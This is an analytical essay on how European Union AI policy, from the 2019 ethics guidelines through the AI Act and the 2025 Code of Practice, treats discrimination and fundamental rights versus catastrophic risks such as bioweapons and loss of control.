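# Fundamental rights, catastrophic risk and the meaning of "AI safety" in European Union policy

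## Two meanings of "AI safety" and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines

"AI safety" means work to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but people disagree about which harms the term covers. In the catastrophe-focused usage, common in AI research, it means preventing very large or irreversible harm, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI. European Union policy grew from a rights-based framing, in which EU institutions judge AI by its effects on people's legal rights, including non-discrimination and privacy, as well as on their physical safety. Both meanings now appear in EU texts, and whether discrimination counts as a safety matter affects which risks AI developers have to assess.

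Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software has learned to mark women down because it was built from the company's past hiring decisions, which mostly favored men. Nobody is injured, but under the rights-based framing this is still a central case of AI harm. Each rejected woman has lost something the law entitles her to, and she will probably never find out why. Her claim does not depend on how many others share it. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) gives the philosophical version of this position, which is that human rights belong equally to each person and a government may not sacrifice one kind of right to secure another. This differs from utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total welfare.

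A large language model might instead guide a user through making a dangerous pathogen. People who hold the catastrophe-focused usage would say that a pandemic cannot be undone, while a court can compensate a rejected applicant and a developer can retrain the hiring tool. Even a small chance of such an event may outweigh a more frequent but lesser harm. Companies and regulators also have little practice with disasters that have not happened yet, whereas discrimination already has its own laws, courts and specialists. On this view, bias is a real problem, but calling it a safety problem draws scarce attention away from dangers that no other field covers.

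The two positions overlap more than they appear to. A pandemic also threatens the right to life, and a person can worry about pathogens and still consider sex discrimination unacceptable. The two sides disagree about which risks should take priority and about the purpose of an institution with "safety" in its name.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the government added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, insisted that it had focused on security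 from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Britain is an imperfect example of the catastrophe-focused usage because it includes fraud, which is a serious crime but not a catastrophe in the sense AI researchers mean. Britain distinguishes security from rights more than vast harms from ordinary ones. Loss of control still stayed within the institute's remit. The government warned in a statement to Parliament on 24 February of risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

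### What EU law protects

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union lists the rights that EU law guarantees, including dignity, life, privacy, data protection and, in Article 21, non-discrimination. Since 2009 it has had the same legal force as the EU treaties. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. These rights mostly apply to private employers through more specific laws, such as the 2006 directive against sex discrimination at work. Lawyers and governments dispute how far the EU, rather than national constitutions, should protect fundamental rights. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* gives this dispute as one reason why a commitment to rights in an AI law does not guarantee their enforcement.

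Under product-safety law, by contrast, the maker of a toy, a lift or a medical device must show that it meets set requirements before selling it in the EU, in some cases with an outside body checking the work. Authorities can later order a dangerous product off the market. This law has traditionally addressed injury and illness, so product inspectors, unlike courts, have had no reason to ask whether an employer discriminated. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, later used similar procedures to protect rights as well. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the Act's cycle of assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards.

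An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. An AI system is the working product around one or more models, with its interface, filters, data and purpose. The same language model can be used in a hiring tool, a tutoring app and a customer-service chatbot. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on system-level factors such as who applies, what the employer asks for and where the cut-off is set. The underlying model may be biased, but it can reject applicants only as part of a system. Dangerous knowledge of pathogens, however, is in the model itself, so any system built on that model can reveal it unless filters prevent this. A law that regulates systems by their use will therefore cover discriminatory hiring tools more easily than the pathogen risk, which is easier to address by regulating models by their capabilities.

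### The guidelines of April 2019

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, began work on AI ethics, it had no AI law and no settled vocabulary. In 2018 it set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. One member, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies threats to the survival of humanity. CSER reported that two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, also contributed advice.

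The group published a draft for comment on 18 December 2018 and presented the final "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" on 8 April 2019. The draft drew more than 500 public comments, according to the European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines are not binding, but they gained official weight immediately because the Commission took them up in its own policy paper the same day. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019) analyses that policy paper for the German think tank cep.

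Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, has three components. It is lawful, it is ethical, and it is robust, both technically and in its social setting. The group left the lawful part largely aside, on the assumption that developers and users obey the law anyway, and wrote about the other two. From fundamental rights it derived four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and why it reached a decision. It then turned the principles into seven requirements for actual systems:

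1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The guidelines list safety and non-discrimination as separate requirements for trustworthy AI, second and fifth on the list, so read literally they do not make discrimination a part of safety. Under technical robustness and safety, the group placed resistance to attack, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. It tied this requirement to the principle of preventing harm. Under non-discrimination, it placed the avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility for people with disabilities, and the involvement of the people a system affects. It tied these to the principle of fairness.

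The guidelines put discrimination under fairness, so they support only the claim that a system can be perfectly safe and still fail to be trustworthy because it discriminates. The group could have treated discrimination as a safety problem too. The safety requirement is meant to prevent harm, a principle that extends to human dignity and mental integrity, and the group asked for particular attention to imbalances of power, such as the one between employer and employee. A woman whom a machine turns down because of her sex has plausibly suffered a harm of that kind. The guidelines used the word "trustworthy" to cover more than safety, but not every later title kept it. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) complained that the first draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI had dropped the word.

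### From the draft to the final text

The separation was less clear in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published four months earlier. The draft had two components instead of three, five principles instead of four (the fifth was beneficence, or doing good) and ten requirements instead of seven. It listed the requirements alphabetically to stress that they were equally important, with separate entries for non-discrimination, robustness and safety. The narrow entry on safety called for a system to work as intended without harming its users, resources or the environment, and a note in brackets described harm to users only in terms of "human physical integrity".

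The entry on robustness, however, mentioned discrimination twice. The group wrote that unintended discrimination may follow if nobody can reproduce a system's results, and that tampering by outsiders may lead to "discrimination, erroneous decisions, or even physical harm". The final text combined robustness and safety into one requirement that no longer mentioned discrimination, and its warning about poor security covered only erroneous decisions and physical harm. The editors may only have been tidying the text as they merged ten headings into seven. But the change removed the one place where the group had described discrimination as a possible result of technical failure, which was about as close as either version came to treating it as a safety problem.

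The catastrophe-focused usage lost more. Section 5.5 of the draft, "Potential longer-term concerns", opened with a warning that the passage had been "highly controversial" within the group and that members had not agreed on it. The section stated that all AI of the time was specialised and needed human experts to set its targets, but argued that some future developments might be very improbable and yet do very great harm. It concluded that risk assessments should take these developments into account and that society should spend resources on learning more about them. Its three examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (machines that form moral judgements and act on them) and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. A footnote described the worry about loss of control much as an AI safety researcher would, explaining that such a self-improving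 system might drift away from human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

In the final guidelines, the group kept a short paragraph under the same heading. It kept the point about rare, high-impact events and asked for regular assessments of the subject. The group moved the three examples from the main text to a footnote, alongside superintelligence and "transformative AI", and noted there that many people consider all of these unrealistic. It removed the explanations of what could go wrong and the call to spend resources on reducing the uncertainty. It also moved the passage from the first chapter, on ethical purpose, to the back of the document, among examples of AI's opportunities and dangers. None of the seven requirements referred to it.

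Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, made the best-known criticism. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody should ever do with AI in Europe. Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe* lists among them lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. Freshfields, a law firm, noted that an earlier, leaked draft had a section of "Red Lines" for uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", whereas the draft of December 2018 had only "critical concerns". In March 2019 Metzinger told an audience at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" (Metzinger,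 2019).

In the passages reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the final text "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best document of its kind in the world. He calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy, and suspects that it served to develop markets. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, was also disappointed. He had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, so he is not an independent source, but the leaked draft supports the central claim about the red lines. Metzinger's charge that the guidelines ignore the long term goes too far, because the final text kept a paragraph on it. The closest thing to a reply from the other side is in the documents, which show that members openly disagreed about the long-term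 scenarios, that the group asked the public for views on them, and that the sceptics' opinion ended up in the footnote.

His list of red lines also covers both meanings of safety, since it includes citizen scoring, a fundamental rights issue, and uncontrollable AI, a catastrophic risk. Both started out as prohibitions and ended up as concerns, so whatever pressure industry applied does not seem to have favoured one meaning over the other.

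### The White Paper of February 2020

On 19 February 2020 the Commission moved from ethics towards legislation with its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a consultation document that set out options for a law. The White Paper made the division between rights and safety explicit. It distinguished material harm, meaning damage to health, life and property, from immaterial harm, such as loss of privacy and discrimination in access to employment. It then discussed risks to fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination, under one heading, and risks to safety and the working of liability rules under another. The leading example under the second heading was a self-driving car that misidentifies an object on the road and causes an accident.

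The Commission kept this separation in the duties it proposed. For training data, it suggested one requirement to give reasonable assurance that a product is safe and another to prevent prohibited discrimination, for instance by using data that adequately represent women and ethnic minorities. Both would apply to the same "high-risk" uses of AI, which the Commission meant to identify by considering safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights together. Discrimination was therefore still not called a safety matter, but developers would have had to address it under the same law, before releasing a product.

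Two members of the expert group, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, thought the White Paper was worse than the guidelines. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they accused the Commission of not listening to its own experts. They approved of the attention to psychological risks but, according to Peschl's summary, found ethics "almost absent". Researchers on existential risk were more favourable. In *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) welcomed the attempt to build what the Commission called an "ecosystem of trust".

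The test for high risk shows that the Commission was mainly thinking of harm from particular uses of AI. An application would normally qualify only if it belonged to a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and was also put to a risky use within it. Recruitment was an exception. It would always count as high-risk because of its importance to individuals and the EU's existing law on equality at work, so the plan clearly covered the hiring tool that rejects women. It was not obvious how the test would apply to a general-purpose model that can help with a pathogen, since such a model belongs to no sector and has no single intended use.

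## How the AI Act put rights and safety under one procedure, 2021 to 2024

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal kept the White Paper's idea of regulating risky uses of AI, but replaced the two-part test of sector and use with a list of high-risk uses that the Commission could later expand. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but it can harmonise national rules so that goods and services move freely between member states. It has used that power for decades to write product-safety laws. The Commission relied mainly on the same power for the AI Act, so it put protections for fundamental rights into a product-safety law.

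Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the proposal with forty years of EU product safety law. They thought it sensible to have different rules for different levels of risk, but doubted that some provisions would achieve much. They also worried that enforcement would be weak and that EU rules would stop member states from adopting their own legitimate AI policies.

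The Act bans a few practices and requires nothing of most AI systems, or only some transparency about their use. It focuses on high-risk AI systems and applies the procedure of product-safety law to them. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under existing EU product law, or a safety component of one, if the product also needs a check by an outside body. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, among them recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and most are included because of risks to people's rights rather than physical danger.

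The Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight are the same either way, and apply to both a surgical robot and a tool that ranks job applicants. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the Act's three protected interests (health, safety and fundamental rights) an "innovative triptych", because product law does not usually refer to fundamental rights.

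### What counts as safety, and what counts as harm

Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It does not define harm, but later articles repeatedly refer to harm to "health, safety or fundamental rights", a phrase that distinguishes safety from rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) lists the senses in which the Act uses "safety" and does not include discrimination among them. The listed senses are product safety, safety at work, public safety, technical robustness, and the physical safety of people and property.

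The Act uses "safety" most narrowly in Article 3(14) (European Commission, *Article 3*), which defines a "safety component" as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". A lift's brake controller qualifies, but a face-recognition panel that often fails to recognise dark-skinned residents does not, unless the failure puts somebody in danger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirmed this reading by amending the Act, so that a component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property.

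Article 3(49), by contrast, brings rights and safety together in its definition of a serious incident. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's 2021 proposal had limited it to physical harm and infrastructure, and had made rights breaches reportable under a separate heading. In the final law, a rights breach does not have to be serious to count, whereas harm to health or property does. This is the closest the Act comes to treating discrimination as a safety matter, though the legislators chose the neutral word "incident".

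Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, address them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 9*). Article 10 requires it to examine its data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A bias that injures people, as when a diagnostic tool misses skin cancer on dark skin, can therefore be a safety problem under the Act, but the provider must look for biases whether or not they threaten safety.

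The recitals, which explain a law without creating duties, restore a link between technical failure and discrimination that the expert group had cut from its ethics guidelines in 2019. According to recital 75, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a lack of technical robustness could have safety impacts or harm fundamental rights, for example through "wrong or biased outputs". Under this wording, discrimination is still not a "safety impact".

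Article 5 bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Safety can thus justify an intrusion on workers' rights that the Act otherwise forbids, which would make little sense if safety already included those rights.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that the word "safety" changed its meaning during the negotiations. In the 2021 proposal it referred to the safety of people. The European Parliament's press release on the political deal of December 2023 described the aim as ensuring that AI "is safe", which makes safety a quality of the machine. The press release is weak evidence of a change, since the definition of a safety component in the final law still refers to people and property. Deepak P. argues more convincingly that if "safe" means only that nothing visibly goes wrong, a system can be safe and keep harming people. For example, an applicant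 whom a machine rejects for reasons connected with her sex may have no explanation of the decision, and without one she cannot prove discrimination.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

In the example of the tool that learned to give women lower scores, the provider is the software company that sells the tool, and the deployer is the employer that uses it. Under the 2026 amendments, their duties under the procedure apply only from December 2027.

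The provider first classifies the system. Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs to a common format. This exception does not apply to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating them from their personal data. This tool is high-risk because ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is profiling.

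The next step is risk management. The provider should recognise that a tool trained on past hiring decisions may repeat the prejudices in them, estimate how often this would happen and how much it would matter, and choose a remedy and a test. The Act does not set a threshold for passing the test, so one company might require that equally qualified women reach the shortlist at least 95% as often as men, while another might accept 80%.

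The provider then examines its training data. EU law gives its strictest protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex. A company that wants to check for racial bias therefore needs permission to use data it would normally have to avoid. The Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems, provided that no other data would do, access is restricted and the company deletes the data after correcting the bias. In 2026 the European Union extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but stated that the extension does not require anyone to look for bias.

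The provider also writes technical documentation and instructions, and builds in logging and a way for a person to intervene. The system must then pass a conformity assessment, the formal check against the requirements. The provider of a CV-screening tool does this assessment itself, and no outside body has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. Outside bodies do check many dangerous products and, in some cases, biometric systems. Independent scrutiny therefore often differs between rights and safety, even though the requirements are the same. Finally, the provider registers the tool in an EU database and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys.

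The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. It must also assign oversight to someone with "the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy" (recital 91). If it uses the tool on existing staff, for example to decide promotions, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the part the tool played, which partly answers Deepak P.'s objection if she knows she can ask.

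Most private employers do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer describes how it will use a system, whom the system may harm and what it will do if that happens. Article 27 of the AI Act limits the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city council that uses software to screen CVs must therefore write an assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same software on ten times as many people is exempt.

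If the bias is discovered after sale, the employer must tell the provider and stop using the tool. The provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products and can order a correction or take the tool off the market. The applicant can complain to that authority, but the Act gives her no compensation, so she must still seek it in court under equality law.

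### Whether product-safety law can protect rights

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that the Act joins two legal traditions with different structures and can fail if it does not account for the differences. They see three sources of trouble: technology changes faster than law, the product-safety perspective affects which problems a regulator notices, and institutions tend to keep working as they always have. In an earlier version, they called the second "a mismatch between means and ends". According to another summary of their argument, the Act may provide too little product safety and too little rights protection.

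The CV-screening tool supports them on several points. An inspector can load a ladder with 150 kilograms and see whether it holds, but a judge in a discrimination case asks whether an employer treated a particular woman worse than a comparable man, and whether it had a lawful reason. A tool can pass every statistical test its maker set and still discriminate against her. Private standards bodies write the detailed standards that companies will follow, and their members' expertise is mostly in engineering. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that these bodies will also need expertise in EU fundamental rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists questions that the Act leaves open, including whether all Charter rights will get equal protection and what role market surveillance authorities will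 play in finding breaches of those rights.

Gasiola and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that measuring risk is compatible with protecting rights, and read the Act as a balancing exercise in two steps. The legislator first weighs the potential harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, which gives the risk that would exist without regulation. It then weighs how much a rule would reduce that risk against the burden it would place on companies and authorities. Courts already balance rights this way, and they can rank one interference as worse than another without assigning a monetary value to either.

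The paper then asks how to combine probability and severity. The obvious answer is expected risk, in which one multiplies the probability of each possible event by its severity and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E and s(E) is the severity of the harm. Under this formula, a terrible but very unlikely harm can produce a small number. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead takes what they call a "severity-first" approach. It bans some practices because of how severe they are, and Annex III lists only uses with severe potential effects. The Act considers probability afterwards, as when Article 6(3) excludes a low-risk system from the high-risk category.

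The result also depends on what counts as an event. If the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of sex, the probability of harm is 0.1% for each application. But for an employer with 20,000 applicants a year, that means about 20 wrongful rejections, and the chance of at least one is practically 100%. A provider could truthfully report either probability. It could also collect very little data, observe no harm and put the probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". The Commission has not prescribed a method, and they warn that companies will have room for risk hacking as long as they can choose their own.

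The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gasiola and colleagues show that the concept of risk can accommodate rights. Almada and Petit's doubts are about the institutions that have to apply it, and the warning about risk hacking supports those doubts. The problem also extends beyond rights. Gasiola and colleagues mention the use of AI to create a bioweapon as one of the events too rare to measure, and a company that counts only observed harms would put its probability at zero as well.

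### General-purpose models enter the bill

Like the White Paper, the 2021 proposal did not fit general-purpose models, because it attached duties to a system's intended purpose. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 went further and would have given developers of "foundation models" their own duties, however the models were used. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

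By then campaigners in Brussels had divided over what the Act should prioritise. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner analysed the policy and campaign documents of civil society organisations that tried to influence the Act. Established digital-rights groups presented fundamental rights as the most pressing issue, while newer groups working specifically on AI wanted the Act to reduce existential risks. Fenner attributes the difference to the groups' institutional setting, organisation and funding. These factors may explain why each group chose its cause, but they do not show which group was right about the risks.

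The catastrophe-focused usage also appeared in Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's State of the Union speech in September 2023. She quoted a public statement by AI researchers and company heads that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But that autumn France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Negotiators reached a deal on the Act on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

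The deal put basic duties, such as documentation, on nearly all general-purpose AI models and heavier duties on those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Although the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, lawyers and campaigners later disputed whether an ordinary harm like discrimination can be "specific to" such capabilities.

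Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A chip performing a thousand trillion of these a second would need over 300 years to reach that number, so developers use many thousands of chips. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold based on criteria that include their number of users. But the default test measures computing power, which is a rough guide to whether a model could help design a weapon and indicates little about whether it is biased. A small, biased model would fall below the threshold even if half of Europe's hiring tools used it.

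Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

For the third duty, they cannot rely on the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, because it covers only high-risk systems.

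Recital 110 gives examples of the systemic risks that Article 55 leaves unlisted, and attributes them to international approaches. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. The legislators did not rank these risks. A recital cannot impose a duty by itself, so whoever turned Article 55 into practical instructions would have to decide how much weight each example deserved.

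### The quarrel over longtermism

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), which the Brussels think tank CEPS published five weeks after the deal, welcomed the Act because it seemed to leave out the extinction risk raised in von der Leyen's speech. The paper criticised longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be the top priority of people alive today. Policymakers normally discount future effects, partly because those effects may never happen. According to CEPS, longtermists set the discount rate at zero, so that vast numbers of future people outweigh everyone now living. CEPS also accused them of overlooking other threats, such as climate change, and of caring only about survival when education, work and health matter too. It wrote that they would rather discuss extinction than regulate the AI already in use in hospitals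 and hiring.

Some of this does not fit the record. The newer groups in Fenner's study were lobbying for provisions in the Act, and Belfield and colleagues, who research existential risk, had supported the Commission's plans for regulation in 2020. Recital 110 also reflects more of their concerns than CEPS's praise implied. It covers loss of control and self-copying models, though it never mentions extinction.

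People who worry about catastrophes can also reply that their argument does not need longtermism. If there were a 1% chance that AI would help someone start a pandemic that killed a million people ten years from now, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths. Discounted at 3% a year, that is about 7,400, still far more than most safety laws prevent, and the victims would mostly be people alive today. CEPS has a stronger case about the 1%, because nobody can measure that probability. If the true figure is one in a million, the same calculation gives less than one expected death.

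## How discrimination left the Code of Practice's mandatory list, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act left the practical instructions for Article 55 to a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but providers of general-purpose AI models can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, chose independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting. About 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and officials took part. The chairs had to decide which risks in recital 110 every signatory must assess, and their decision changed over eight months.

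| Version | Risks on the main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale, harmful manipulation; large-scale, illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the main list |
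| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | On a separate list "for potential consideration" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | An example that signatories draw on when looking for further risks |

The law firms DLA Piper and Latham & Watkins list the same six risks in their summaries of the first draft, with discrimination last. CDT Europe (2024), a digital-rights group in Brussels, feared that companies would read the order as a ranking. It argued that the drafters had put speculative dangers ahead of harms researchers already had evidence for. It also saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the risk of biological attacks or cyberattacks. CDT Europe was judging the models of 2024, and their successors are far more capable.

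CDT Europe also objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal". A minority may be too small for discrimination against it to count as large-scale, even though the right to non-discrimination exists mainly to protect minorities. CDT Europe wanted the Code to cover bias in any decision with serious consequences for a person.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes discrimination as a risk "from model propensities". A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as scoring women lower, whereas a capability is something it can do, such as finding a flaw in software. The draft's examples include the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and discriminatory patterns that pass from one model into many products. These examples fit a CV-screening tool well. But the AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities",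 so the draft's description was open to a legal objection.

In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had "sharpened" the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to models' high-impact capabilities. They called the removed risks serious but thought other laws addressed them better. Critics were nearly right to describe the new secondary list as optional. A signatory had to select a risk from it only if the model would foreseeably pose that risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and the signatory made that judgement itself.

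A model needs advanced skills to escape human control, whereas even a crude model can be biased. This explains the change better than the difference between capabilities and propensities, which explains it only partly because the chairs also described loss of control partly in terms of propensities, yet kept it on the mandatory list.

### The dispute over "specific to high-impact capabilities"

The chairs defended their reading in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final Code on systemic risk. They wrote that the Act's definition, at its core, requires a risk to be specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and they urged the Commission to state that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier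 of capabilities".

CDT Europe had answered this argument on 18 March, a week after the third draft, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination, and that under the Act systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Since the Act lets the Commission write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights, CDT Europe found it odd that a code could neglect them without consequence.

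In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) write that legislators mentioned discrimination in recital 110 deliberately. Caroli had worked on the Act as a Parliament staffer. They say the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI, which asks companies to attend to bias as well as weapons. This is good evidence of what the legislators had in mind, but weaker evidence of what they enacted, because the words "specific to" are in Article 3(65) and a recital cannot remove them.

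CDT Europe then went through the other laws on which the chairs relied:

- **The AI Act's rules on systems.** A product can contain a frontier model without being high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users adequate technical information, and CDT Europe argued that the duty to examine data for bias does not reach a model that another company trained.
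- **The General Data Protection Regulation.** Whether this privacy law applies to a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its risk assessments cover only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It regulates dominant platforms, known as gatekeepers, and contains no duties specific to fundamental rights.

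The chairs have the better argument on hiring. The provider of a CV-screening tool will have to manage the risk of bias under Article 9, and it can correct the scores or switch to another model. CDT Europe therefore goes too far in concluding that the provision will not cover risks from the underlying model. Its objection is stronger for a general chatbot that steers women away from engineering when they ask for career advice, because such a chatbot is not a recruitment system and the high-risk duties would probably not apply to it.

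The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to one safety standard instead of certifying each vehicle separately. The comparison fits pathogen risks better than discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends more on the product built around the model.

CDT Europe also argued that rights risks are related to advanced capabilities. It cited *Dialect Prejudice Predicts AI Decisions About People's Character, Employability, and Criminality*, a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They gave five language models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and compared the traits, jobs and verdicts that the models associated with the writers. The prompts never mentioned race, and in one version of the experiment each pair of texts had the same meaning.

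The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted these speakers in 68.7% of cases, against 62.1% for speakers of standard English, and chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases, against 22.8%. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less open racism but stronger hidden prejudice. Training with human feedback did not remove the hidden prejudice.

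In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui and colleagues reported that every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found more bias when the prompt explicitly described someone as a dialect speaker than when it only showed the dialect. The two studies support CDT Europe's factual argument more than its legal one. Prejudice that grows with model size does seem connected to capability, but bias found in every tested model is hard to call specific to the most advanced ones.

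### Letters to the Commission

On 25 March 2025, current and former lawmakers wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. As Fortune (2025) reported, they warned that voluntary tests could allow providers that "adopt more extreme political positions" to distort European elections. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, who told Fortune that the political climate may have contributed to the weaker draft. The lawmakers insisted that they had never meant to make the assessment of rights risks voluntary. However, a court would give more weight to the wording of Article 3(65), which they had agreed to, than to a letter written a year later.

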